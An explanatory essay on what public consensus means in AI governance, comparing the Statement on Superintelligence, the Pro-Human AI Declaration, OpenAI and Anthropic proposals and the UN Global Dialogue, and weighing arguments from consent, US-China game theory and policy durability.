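# Public consensus as a goal of AI governance: how it is built and how it is measured

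## What consensus means, and how it differs from majority support

In AI governance, public consensus means broad agreement across a population about what developers may do with AI and on what conditions. Democracies usually settle such matters by majority vote or leave them to a regulator. Several prominent proposals from 2025 and 2026 call for wider public agreement, either as a condition for or a goal of decisions about frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time) and superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks). One of them, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, uses the phrase "public buy-in" but sets no threshold for it.

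Much of the research on how a public might reach agreement is about deliberation, a structured discussion in which people hear evidence and give each other reasons before they decide. A whole country cannot deliberate at once, so organisers often convene a mini-public, a small group drawn by lot to resemble the population and deliberate on its behalf. Whether such methods succeed depends on what counts as agreement, and institutions that work by consensus have used the word "consensus" in at least four senses.

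### From unanimity to rough consensus

Unanimity, the strictest form of consensus, requires everyone to say yes. It protects every participant but also gives each one a veto. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, calls unanimity the ideal but explains that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, does not require it because one intransigent person could stop all work by repeating "No!" The United Nations uses a softer version, which Hill (2015) describes in *Paragraph on "Consensus"*. The chair proposes a text, and it passes "by consensus" if nobody formally objects. A single delegation can still block the text, but because silence counts as agreement, the outcome does not distinguish supporters from those who decided that objecting was not worth the trouble.

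A supermajority requires some fixed share above half, such as two thirds. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a large academic project that rates the world's political systems, associates simple majorities with a "majoritarian" principle of concentrated power and supermajorities with a "consensual" principle of power-sharing and a voice for all groups. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, notes that V-Dem uses neither principle in its measurements. A supermajority is appealing because anyone can check it, but the count doesn't show who is in the minority or how strongly they object.

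Standards bodies look at the dissenters instead. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013) gives the definition shared by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, as "general agreement" without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from "any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, though a note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity". Applying this definition takes judgement. An important part of the concerned interests presumably includes a whole industry or region but not a lone complainant, and somebody has to decide the cases in between.

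The IETF's "rough consensus" goes further and lets a decision stand over a continuing objection. Working groups do not vote, partly because the IETF has no formal members and so no clear way to decide who would get a vote. Instead, a chair reviews the objections and can declare rough consensus if the group has truly considered each one and made an informed decision that it has been answered or is too minor to block progress.

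Resnick gives two cases to show how little the headcount matters. In one, a hundred participants endorse a protocol and a few object that it will congest the network and has no mechanism to back off. If nobody responds to the point, there is no consensus, however many people say the document is ready. In the other, a small group of experts has already answered a member's objection, and that member recruits a hundred colleagues to repeat it. If none of them has anything to add, the chair can still find rough consensus. (An older IETF document had noted that 51% does not qualify and that 99% is better than rough. Resnick rejects the idea that any percentage can settle the matter.)

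Rough consensus therefore sets the loosest requirement of the four for the outcome and probably the strictest for the process. It works poorly for national questions about AI. Engineers can test a claim about network congestion, and a chair with technical judgement can tell a good answer from a bad one, subject to appeal. There is no comparable judge for the objections of a citizen who opposes superintelligence on religious grounds or because it would put too much power in the hands of a few companies.

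For a whole public, the most usable definition of consensus is close to the one standards bodies use. Consensus is general agreement that goes beyond a majority and leaves no large group in sustained opposition. Unanimity is unattainable among so many people, and looking only for a supermajority can miss that kind of opposition.

### Settlements that resemble consensus

Compromise is one of several outcomes that can look like consensus from outside. Each side gives something up, and both may still think the result is wrong. Resnick accepts trading one engineering goal against another, such as processor speed against power consumption, but considers horse-trading harmful. In horse-trading, two people each drop a valid objection so that both of their proposals get through, which leaves the group with two unsolved problems when it might have had one.

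Consent is permission, and people often give it because the alternative looks worse. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) use the example of environmental groups that accept "responsible development" in mediation because they expect irresponsible development otherwise, even though it is not their first choice. Acquiescence is weaker than consent, because a minority still thinks a plan is deeply flawed but has run out of energy to fight it. Under IETF principles this is capitulation, and the objection still needs an answer even if the minority stops raising it. People who lack interest never had an objection to withdraw, but a proposal that nobody opposes and nobody much wants does not have consensus either.

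The line between consensus and capitulation is fine, because the IETF accepts "not my favorite solution, but I can live with it" as real consensus. Someone who capitulates still has a specific objection, which a yes-or-no poll question will not reveal. Other kinds of settlement can still be legitimate, even though they don't satisfy a proposal that requires consensus. Reber lists compromise and "acquiescence to difference" alongside consensus as ways for citizens to reach agreement, and plenty of good law rests on compromise.

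### Agreement among people who think differently

The people of a modern country don't all share a religion or a moral theory, but they can still reach consensus on some questions. Three ideas from political theory describe how.

The American philosopher John Rawls called the first an overlapping consensus. People whose religious and moral outlooks diverge can still agree on one political conception of justice, as Rawls (1989), in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, argues, and each group supports it for moral reasons of its own. Religious toleration is a standard illustration. Some Christians support it because each person answers to God for their own beliefs, followers of Kant because they value autonomy, and followers of John Stuart Mill because they value individuality and the free interplay of ideas. The rule is the same and the reasons differ. (Usage varies here.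 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, philosophers in that field often use "consensus" for the view that public justifications need shared or accessible reasons, and "convergence" for the view that allows unshared ones.)

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applies Rawls's idea to the choice of principles for AI systems, and considers human rights as a candidate. Some people support human rights because they hold life sacred, others because they see a contract between state and citizen, and others because rights have a good record of preventing harm. Scholars have also found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But rights against being harmed, which have wide support, give an AI system little guidance about what to prioritise. Rights to goods and services would give more guidance but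 have much less support worldwide.

Dryzek and Niemeyer make a related objection to Rawls. They argue that nearly all the supporters of toleration in the standard example are liberals of some kind, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Even these supporters may favor different courses of action when they apply the principle to a hard case.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a kind of agreement that requires less common ground. People agree on a result and on some narrow reasons for it, without settling the fundamental principle. When an abstraction divides them, they turn to something more particular. Sunstein had mainly courts in mind but extended the idea to democratic life as a whole.

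*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in 2025, is a clear recent case of people agreeing on AI policy for different reasons. It brought together two groups with opposed forecasts. One expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade. The other expected gradual change, with humans outperforming the best AI systems in many jobs for at least fifty years. Both agreed that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should regularly evaluate AI systems, and that current AI should have no autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They disagreed about why these things matter. The first group thinks most safeguards will fail as AI becomes superhuman unless researchers can make its goals match human ones, while the second puts more trust in other means of control.

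Dryzek and Niemeyer suppose that Rawls would call such agreements insecure because no shared moral commitment holds them in place, but they report that mediation practitioners say experience contradicts this worry. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend the approach to AI policy researchers divided over near-term and long-term risks, but treat it as a stopgap for cases in which action is urgent and the underlying dispute will not end soon. If used too early, it can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy.

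The third idea, meta-consensus, does not require people to agree on the result. Dryzek and Niemeyer distinguish agreement about values, about facts and about what to do, and give each a "meta" counterpart. In these, people recognise the disputed values as legitimate, accept the disputed factual beliefs as credible, or agree on which options to consider.

Their main case is the Bloomfield Track, a contested road through rainforest in northern Australia. One group put the local community first and thought the road served it. A second put the environment first and wanted the road closed. A third also put the environment first but wanted to keep the road, because they believed tourism would make more people care about the forest. The first and third groups had an incompletely theorized agreement, since they supported the road for different reasons. All three had a meta-consensus on values, because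 nobody was hostile to either the community or the environment. When a citizens' jury of twelve discussed the road, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors at the start. By the end, seven wanted closure and the rest did not, but the jurors had come to agree that the real choice was whether to close the road or keep it open in some form.

That last kind of agreement makes the result less arbitrary even if the public has to vote in the end. With three or more options, majority voting can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner. This doesn't happen if people agree that the options lie along one line, say from a ban on superintelligence through licensing to no rules, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. One option can then beat every other head to head.

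Meta-consensus and consensus can occur separately. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, defines meta-consensus slightly differently, as a shared understanding of how values and arguments bear on the choice, and points out that a group can agree on a conclusion without any shared reasoning. In Flechtner's AI example, groups of five language models discussed topics from real citizens' assemblies. Their discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the models began with roughly a third of the diversity of human participants and made only small gains in shared reasoning. Such a group may agree only because its members' views were similar at the start.

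Meta-consensus can also go wrong when campaigners shape how people see an issue. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that before Australia's vote on becoming a republic, most people saw the question on a single dimension, elitist versus non-elitist, because campaigners had framed it that way by attacking a "politician's republic". After a random sample of citizens deliberated, the main division was between republicans and monarchists.

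### What 70% support leaves open

Suppose 70% of a country's adults support a rule that no company may release a frontier AI model until outside auditors have tested it.

In one version of the country, support is close to 70% in every region. The other 30% are spread across all the parties, and most of them have no strong view of the rule. In the second version, one region holds 35% of the population, and 80% of its people oppose the rule because AI companies are its main employers. Elsewhere only about 3% oppose it. The national figure and the headline are the same in both versions, because 0.35 × 80% plus 0.65 × 3% is roughly 30%.

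Both countries pass a two-thirds test and neither is unanimous, but only the first has consensus. Its dissenters are indifferent, which doesn't undermine consensus as long as the 70% really want the rule. In the second country, an important part of the concerned interests is in sustained opposition, and a party built on that opposition could win most of the region's seats. Even a 90% majority might not produce consensus there if the remaining 10% all lived in one place and felt strongly enough.

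Anyone who claims consensus therefore has to specify who must agree. The standards bodies count interests as well as people, and for AI, those affected could range from a company's employees to citizens of countries with no say in the rule. A national figure is not enough to distinguish the two countries above without a breakdown by region and party.

A claim of consensus also has to specify the text people agree on. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreement on abstract formulas such as freedom of speech, which helps people write a constitution, from agreement on particular practices, which lets them live under one. Abstract agreement on AI is easy to reach. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and privacy. Stix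 and Maas warn that a formula like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" may only hide a dispute that would surface once someone specified the safety tests. The 70% who want audits may well disagree about who should conduct them and what counts as passing.

Consensus also depends on how strongly people agree or object. Resnick advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with choice A, and why, rather than whether everyone is OK with it, which invites every mild dislike. The same group can appear to agree when asked the first question and appear divided when asked the second.

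Defining consensus also means settling how long the agreement must last. Rawls, in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, calls an agreement that rests only on self-interest or group interest a modus vivendi, "dependent on a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". A company that backs audits because they burden its rivals more will stop backing them when that changes. Sincere agreements can expire too, and Stix and Maas call incompletely theorized ones brittle because nobody has worked out their limits. The joint essay in Asterisk describes one such limit in a footnote. The group that expects rapid change thinks it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems, once developers have rigorously shown that the systems are safe to trust. The two sides agree about current AI but could disagree about a later model without either changing its mind.

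## What recent AI governance proposals ask the public to agree to

Two prominent proposals, the Statement on Superintelligence and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, make public agreement a condition for building superintelligence. The same organisation was involved in both. Other proposals from 2025 and 2026 give the public something to decide without asking for consensus, or seek agreement among companies, legislators or governments. Most of them omit at least one detail needed to tell whether agreement has been reached.

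### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably". (A 2015 statement on editing the human germline similarly paired safety with "broad societal consensus".) FLI has counted more than 71,000 signatures on the statement's website. This count shows the campaign's reach but doesn't measure public opinion, since only people who agreed had a reason to sign.

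Under the statement, the prohibition on superintelligence could be lifted only if scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. The wording "not lifted before" makes these two conditions a minimum, so someone could sign the statement and still want to keep the prohibition after both were met.

The scientific condition is about whether development will be safe and controllable, but the public condition doesn't specify what people must support. They might buy into superintelligence in general, one developer's project, or a set of terms about who owns the system and who benefits. A voter could accept superintelligence from a public body and reject the same system from a private company. "Strong" is also unclear, because it could describe the number of supporters or how firmly they hold their view.

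What the signatories want to prohibit depends on how superintelligence is defined. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system could meet that definition while people still beat it at many others, so a prohibition based on it would start earlier than one that waits for AI to greatly outperform humans at essentially everything.

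Signatories quoted in the press release interpret the statement differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures, although the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used the word "moratorium". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes what it would take to "safely advance toward superintelligence", including a much stronger say for the public. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore thinks creating superintelligent machines is immoral and "completely unnecessary".

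People support the same prohibition for different reasons, which makes this what Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement. It will probably hold as long as superintelligence looks dangerous. If scientists came to agree that superintelligence was safe, that would remove Russell's stated objection but not Moore's.

The press release's only hint about how FLI might recognise buy-in comes from Anthony Aguirre, FLI's co-founder, who complains that AI developers never asked humanity whether superintelligence is OK, and adds, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." FLI had asked by commissioning a national poll in the United States. If a poll can show that buy-in is missing, a later poll could presumably show that the public has given it, but FLI does not specify the question, the percentage or the countries that would count.

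A coalition of faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration on March 4, 2026. According to the press release (Hardin, 2026), members wrote the text over several in-person workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* has a clause headed "No Superintelligence Race" that sets nearly the same two conditions as the 2025 statement, with two small but important changes in wording.

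The first change is that the Declaration requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", where the 2025 statement says "will be done". Scientists might well believe that a careful team can build superintelligence safely but doubt that the companies racing to build it will. That view would satisfy the Declaration but not the statement. The second change is that the prohibition lasts "until" the conditions hold, which suggests more strongly than the statement's "not lifted before" that the prohibition should then end.

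The campaign site, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists organisations including the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies. This range is better evidence of broad agreement than a count of signatures, at least under the standards bodies' definition of consensus, which depends on whether any important interest is opposed. However, the list includes none of the companies that build the leading AI models. The signatories also agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a union could endorse the document without accepting the exact terms for lifting the prohibition.

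Some of the Declaration's demands do not depend on public agreement. The coalition treats human control as "non-negotiable" and wants an off-switch in powerful AI systems regardless of what the public thinks of superintelligence. According to a summary by AI Productivity, it also wants democratic authority over major changes that AI brings to society. An elected government could exercise that authority by ordinary majority.

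People who restate the two conditions often drop or soften the public one. Russell's description of the 2025 statement mentions only safety, as does the poll finding on superintelligence that FLI highlighted. AI Productivity's summary mentions only a "safety consensus". A later poll on the Declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, kept both conditions but replaced "buy-in" with "strong public support". Support is easier to measure than buy-in but may be weaker, since people can support a policy in a survey without feeling any stake in it.

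### OpenAI on who should decide

OpenAI has said since 2023 that companies should not decide the future of AI alone, but it has changed its position several times on who else should help decide.

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed that the world's people "democratically decide" the bounds and defaults of AI systems. Bounds are the outer limits on what a system may do, and defaults are how it behaves when a user has not chosen otherwise. Individual users would keep a lot of control within wide bounds. They said they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this decision but planned to experiment.

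OpenAI's 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" did not offer the public a choice about whether to build superintelligence. OpenAI thought that trying to stop it would be risky and difficult because the cost of building it falls every year and more groups are trying, so even "something like a global surveillance regime" might not work. It wanted other bodies to handle safety and speed. An international authority, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would check the most powerful projects. Governments could run a joint project, or the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. The public would "democratically" decide how the systems should behave, which a worldwide majority vote could do without consensus.

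OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for US federal law, would leave decisions about the pace of AI to "democratic processes", by which the company means representative government. The blueprint also refers several times to an "emerging consensus" on frontier safety, and its evidence is three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI wants Congress to turn the laws' common requirements, such as published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, into national law.

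The "consensus" is agreement among legislators in only three of the fifty states. Legislatures can agree on a rule that most of their voters have never heard of, or fail to pass one that most voters want. The blueprint would have Congress override state laws on the same risks, so a state whose legislators disagreed with the "consensus" could no longer set its own frontier safety rules.

The blueprint is more specific about what happens when experts object. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

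In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that labs be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and setting the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what models do.

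Altman and Brockman mostly propose an agreement between companies. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and think every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind. But they also write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which is a much bigger question than the 2023 question of bounds and defaults.

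According to Constantin, the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that did not. That leaves the public little definite to agree to. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) goes further in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that shares the post's title, and calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a bit harsh, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards would restrain a lab if an outsider judged the evidence. But without an outside judge, a lab could declare its own safeguards sufficient.

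### Agreement among states at the United Nations

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual United Nations meeting for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Its first meeting did not require participants to agree on anything. It took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

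The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and set its rules. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, draft a summary of each meeting. States do not negotiate the summary or vote on it, so it represents the Co-Chairs' view of where opinions converge. The Dialogue does not cover military AI.

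The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a harder task because it requires agreement among states. Its Co-Chairs must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". The resolution sets no threshold for agreement and has no fallback if governments cannot reach it. The result would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the Dialogue continues.

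A more ambitious draft from July 2025 planned intergovernmental negotiations on a declaration (United Nations, 2025). CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes the switch to consultations as the most significant change from that draft. Negotiators typically have to settle a declaration's wording line by line, whereas "common understandings" could be little more than a list of shared topics.

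The Assembly adopted the final resolution "by consensus, without a vote" (Mishra and Manger, 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*). In UN usage, this means that no delegation formally objected. The resolution created a place to discuss AI rules, but its adoption is not evidence that governments agree on what those rules should be.

The first summary, which the Co-Chairs released in September 2026, found four areas of "emerging convergence". UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them:

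- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly anyone would object to the four areas of convergence, and none of them would require a developer to stop doing anything. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions had urged the Co-Chairs to name cases in which there is clear or emerging consensus for a prohibition or moratorium, such as biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring and AI that meaningfully enhances chemical or biological threats. The four areas do not include any of these examples.

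Including more countries gives the UN process legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything specific. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as the central tension of the process. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, point out that the United States was absent from the Dialogue and that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. Without the United States, even a specific agreement would lack the government with the most direct power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

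Even if states reached a common understanding, it would not be a public consensus. Diplomats speak for governments, and a government can join an international agreement that its population is divided over or knows nothing about.

### The terms side by side

The table lists the terms of each proposal. One proposal, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies on regulation. A dash marks a term that a proposal leaves open.

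| Proposal | Who must agree | On what | Threshold | Who judges | If agreement fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Scientists and the public | Scientists: that development will be safe and controllable. Public: — | "Broad" (scientists), "strong" (public) | — | The prohibition stays |
| Future of Life Institute, Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) | Scientists and the public | Scientists: that development can be safe and controllable. Public: — | "Broad" (scientists), "strong" (public) | — | The prohibition stays |
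| OpenAI, 2023 | People around the world | Bounds and defaults for AI systems | "Democratically" | — | — |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | US Congress | A national law built on three state laws | Ordinary legislation | Congress; CAISI only advises on releases | State laws stay in force |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Frontier labs, and "society" on the ultimate limit | How far AI may exceed people | — | — | — |
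| UN General Assembly, second Dialogue (2027) | UN member states | Priority areas for AI governance | — | Co-Chairs lead the consultations | — |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Legislators | Risk assessment, testing and limits on pace | Ordinary legislation | Government and outside evaluators | — |

The threshold column lists only "broad" and "strong" for the two FLI-backed texts, and these words don't distinguish 55% support from 85%. The more serious gap is that nobody has the job of judging whether support is sufficient. Whichever legislature or treaty body enacted the prohibition would probably decide when to lift it, with public buy-in as one argument among many in a political decision. A government could call 51% support strong if it wanted superintelligence, or wait indefinitely for consensus if it didn't.

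Neither text specifies which country's public must agree, an omission that matters more for superintelligence than for most technologies. The two texts leave open whether a company in California could proceed if Americans agreed and Indians did not, even though the risks they describe would also reach India.

The last column matters most to anyone who expects disagreement to continue. Under the statement and the Declaration, the prohibition stays in place while people disagree, so supporters of superintelligence have to persuade everyone else. If the labs fail to agree on OpenAI's limits, or states fail to agree at the UN, nothing in those proposals stops development in the meantime. Two people who both want "public agreement on AI" could therefore want opposite things to happen while the public remains divided.

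### How common the goal is

Of these texts, only the statement and the Declaration make broad public agreement a condition, and they use much of the same wording to do so. OpenAI wanted a democratic decision in 2023 and left a decision to "society" in November 2026, but a majority could make either decision without broad agreement. The blueprint relies on Congress, and the UN process relies on governments.

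*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements, none of which depends on whether the public agrees: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

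The public still has a role in Amodei's account, in which detailed risk reports improve "societal oversight" and democratic governments help set the pace of development alongside industry. But Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The company's own judgement about safety, rather than a lack of public support, would then trigger the halt.

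A plan like this is easier to carry out than one that waits for consensus. A regulator can check whether a company completed a test or waited 60 days, and nobody has to decide whether public support is strong. Under Amodei's approach, someone must still choose how much risk is acceptable, because a test can estimate the chance that a model will cause harm but not whether people should have to accept that risk. Amodei and the OpenAI blueprint would both leave most of that choice to elected governments, working with technical advisers and the companies.

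## Why consensus is sought, and the case against requiring it

Supporters of public agreement on advanced AI expect it to make the risks legitimate, reassure rivals in a race, help rules survive elections and lead to better decisions. All four arguments support giving the public more of a say. They are weaker as arguments for a rule that nobody may act without consensus, and such a rule also has drawbacks.

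### Consent to risk

The argument from legitimacy has a moral premise, that nobody may expose other people to a grave risk without their agreement, and a factual premise, that frontier AI exposes everyone to such a risk, including people who never use it. The conclusion is that developers need the public's agreement before they go further.

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, applies this to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Altman may be right about the trade, but Austin objects that nobody elected him to make it.

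Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, makes a more practical version of the argument in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). A social license is a community's continuing acceptance of an industry, which a company can lose even when it has every legal permit. Frazier thinks the frontier labs' license is already under strain. Opposition to data centres is growing, many people doubt that they will share in the gains from AI, and a few private companies write the "constitutions" that specify the values their models should follow. He expects the threat of mass opposition to grow if the labs ignore these problems.

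Frazier's remedy is a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, selected at random to represent the country and serving two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, members would choose three constitutions from those submitted by labs, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would check the submissions for gaps and undue risks, and could ask the Council to amend a constitution that newer models had made inadequate. Labs could decline to adopt any of the three, but would then lose access to federal contracts that required one.

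The Council would probably have real influence, since few labs would want to give up government business. But its members would decide how models behave, not whether companies should build more powerful ones, and people outside the United States could not take part. Frazier also sets no voting rule, so 51 members could presumably outvote 49.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describes a license from the people most affected. Tang says that for each category of AI risk, Taiwan's assemblies include people harmed by that kind of system, who help set the terms on which it may enter the country. This fits the moral premise better than choosing participants by national lottery, though superintelligence would affect everyone.

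The moral premise rules out too much. Drivers, airlines and chemical plants all impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Holding AI back does too, for example to patients whose diseases it might have helped cure. Defenders can reply that people accept ordinary risks through elected governments, which set limits and make wrongdoers compensate their victims, whereas nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed most of humanity. That is a good reason to demand far more than usual before anyone takes such a risk, but it doesn't make consensus the same as consent. If 85% of a population agrees to a risk, the other 15% have not consented, and the most anyone can offer them is a fair procedure whose result they have reason to accept.

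### Assurance between rivals

Even a public that wants AI to slow down may not get its way if its government fears that another country will race ahead. The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a way around this in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They describe two nested races, one between labs and one between the United States and China, and compare both to a stag hunt, a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the rest go hungry. The stag represents AI development slow enough to make safe, and the hare represents the lead that one lab or country gains by racing on.

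One argument is that a global citizens' assembly (a group chosen by lot that meets over several days or weeks and writes recommendations) could make a shared slowdown in AI development possible. It starts from the premise that each side would rather slow down together than race, but would rather race than slow down alone. Each will therefore slow down only if it trusts the other to do the same, which requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. The assembly could be that witness if it represented the whole world and was independent of labs and governments.

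The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the United States first in each pair. "Pace" means slowing down enough for safety work to keep up.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both countries slow down, each gets 4, and either would drop to 3 by racing. If both race, each gets 2, and either would drop to 0 by slowing down alone. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria because neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. The two countries can therefore get stuck in the race even though both would prefer to slow down together.

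How much trust a slowdown requires depends on the payoffs. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing will pace with probability *q*. Pacing then gives Washington an expected payoff of 4*q*, and racing gives 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is *q* + 2. Pacing is better only when *q* is above two thirds, so a government that is 60% sure its rival will pace should still race.

Several other writers think cooperation is in each country's interest. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also use the stag hunt, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls a similar structure a "trust dilemma". Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. But Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma,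 in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

Raising one number in the table turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If a country gets 5 instead of 3 for racing while its rival paces, perhaps because its leaders expect a decisive military lead, it should race even when it is certain that the rival will pace. More trust would then make no difference. A third possibility comes up in a discussion of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If leaders think disaster is very unlikely and value winning more than they fear losing, both may prefer a race to a shared pause. The stag hunt therefore applies only if both governments already take the danger seriously.

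In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote that nobody knew how Washington or Beijing would respond to a call for pacing, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had shown little enthusiasm for the idea. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that so far only Washington appears to promote the story of a race to superintelligence. If that is right, better intelligence about China might do more to change American beliefs than an assembly would.

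Landemore and Tang are right that evaluators cannot reassure a rival government when the labs engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply. An assembly could set the thresholds and vouch for independent inspectors. But only the governments could give those inspectors access to data centres in the United States and China, and Washington would have reason to doubt that the assembly's Chinese members could speak freely.

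An assembly might have more effect through domestic politics. If American voters had publicly backed a slowdown, an American government that cheated would lose votes at the next election, and Beijing could take that into account. Washington would get much less reassurance in return, because China's leaders don't face competitive elections.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes an agreement that does not rely on trust. The two governments would agree on early warning signs of catastrophe, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and on which development steps must slow or pause when those signs appear. Cheating has to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that each side does better by complying. In the table, early detection would raise the payoff of the side that was cheated, because it could rejoin the race sooner.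 If that payoff rose from 0 to 1, the trust each side needed would fall from two thirds to one half.

Even perfect detection of violations might not persuade China to accept an AI deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. A citizens' assembly cannot make such a threat, so it could help two governments that already want a deal but probably could not make them want one.

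### Rules that outlast a government

Rules for frontier AI have to last longer than one government. A rule that only one party supports is at risk whenever that party loses an election. Support from all the main parties makes a rule much safer, so it is worth the effort to get broad agreement first.

President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a decision China-US Focus describes as part of a turn towards deregulation. Any president can cancel an executive order with a signature, so the case illustrates the weakness of executive orders as much as the importance of party support.

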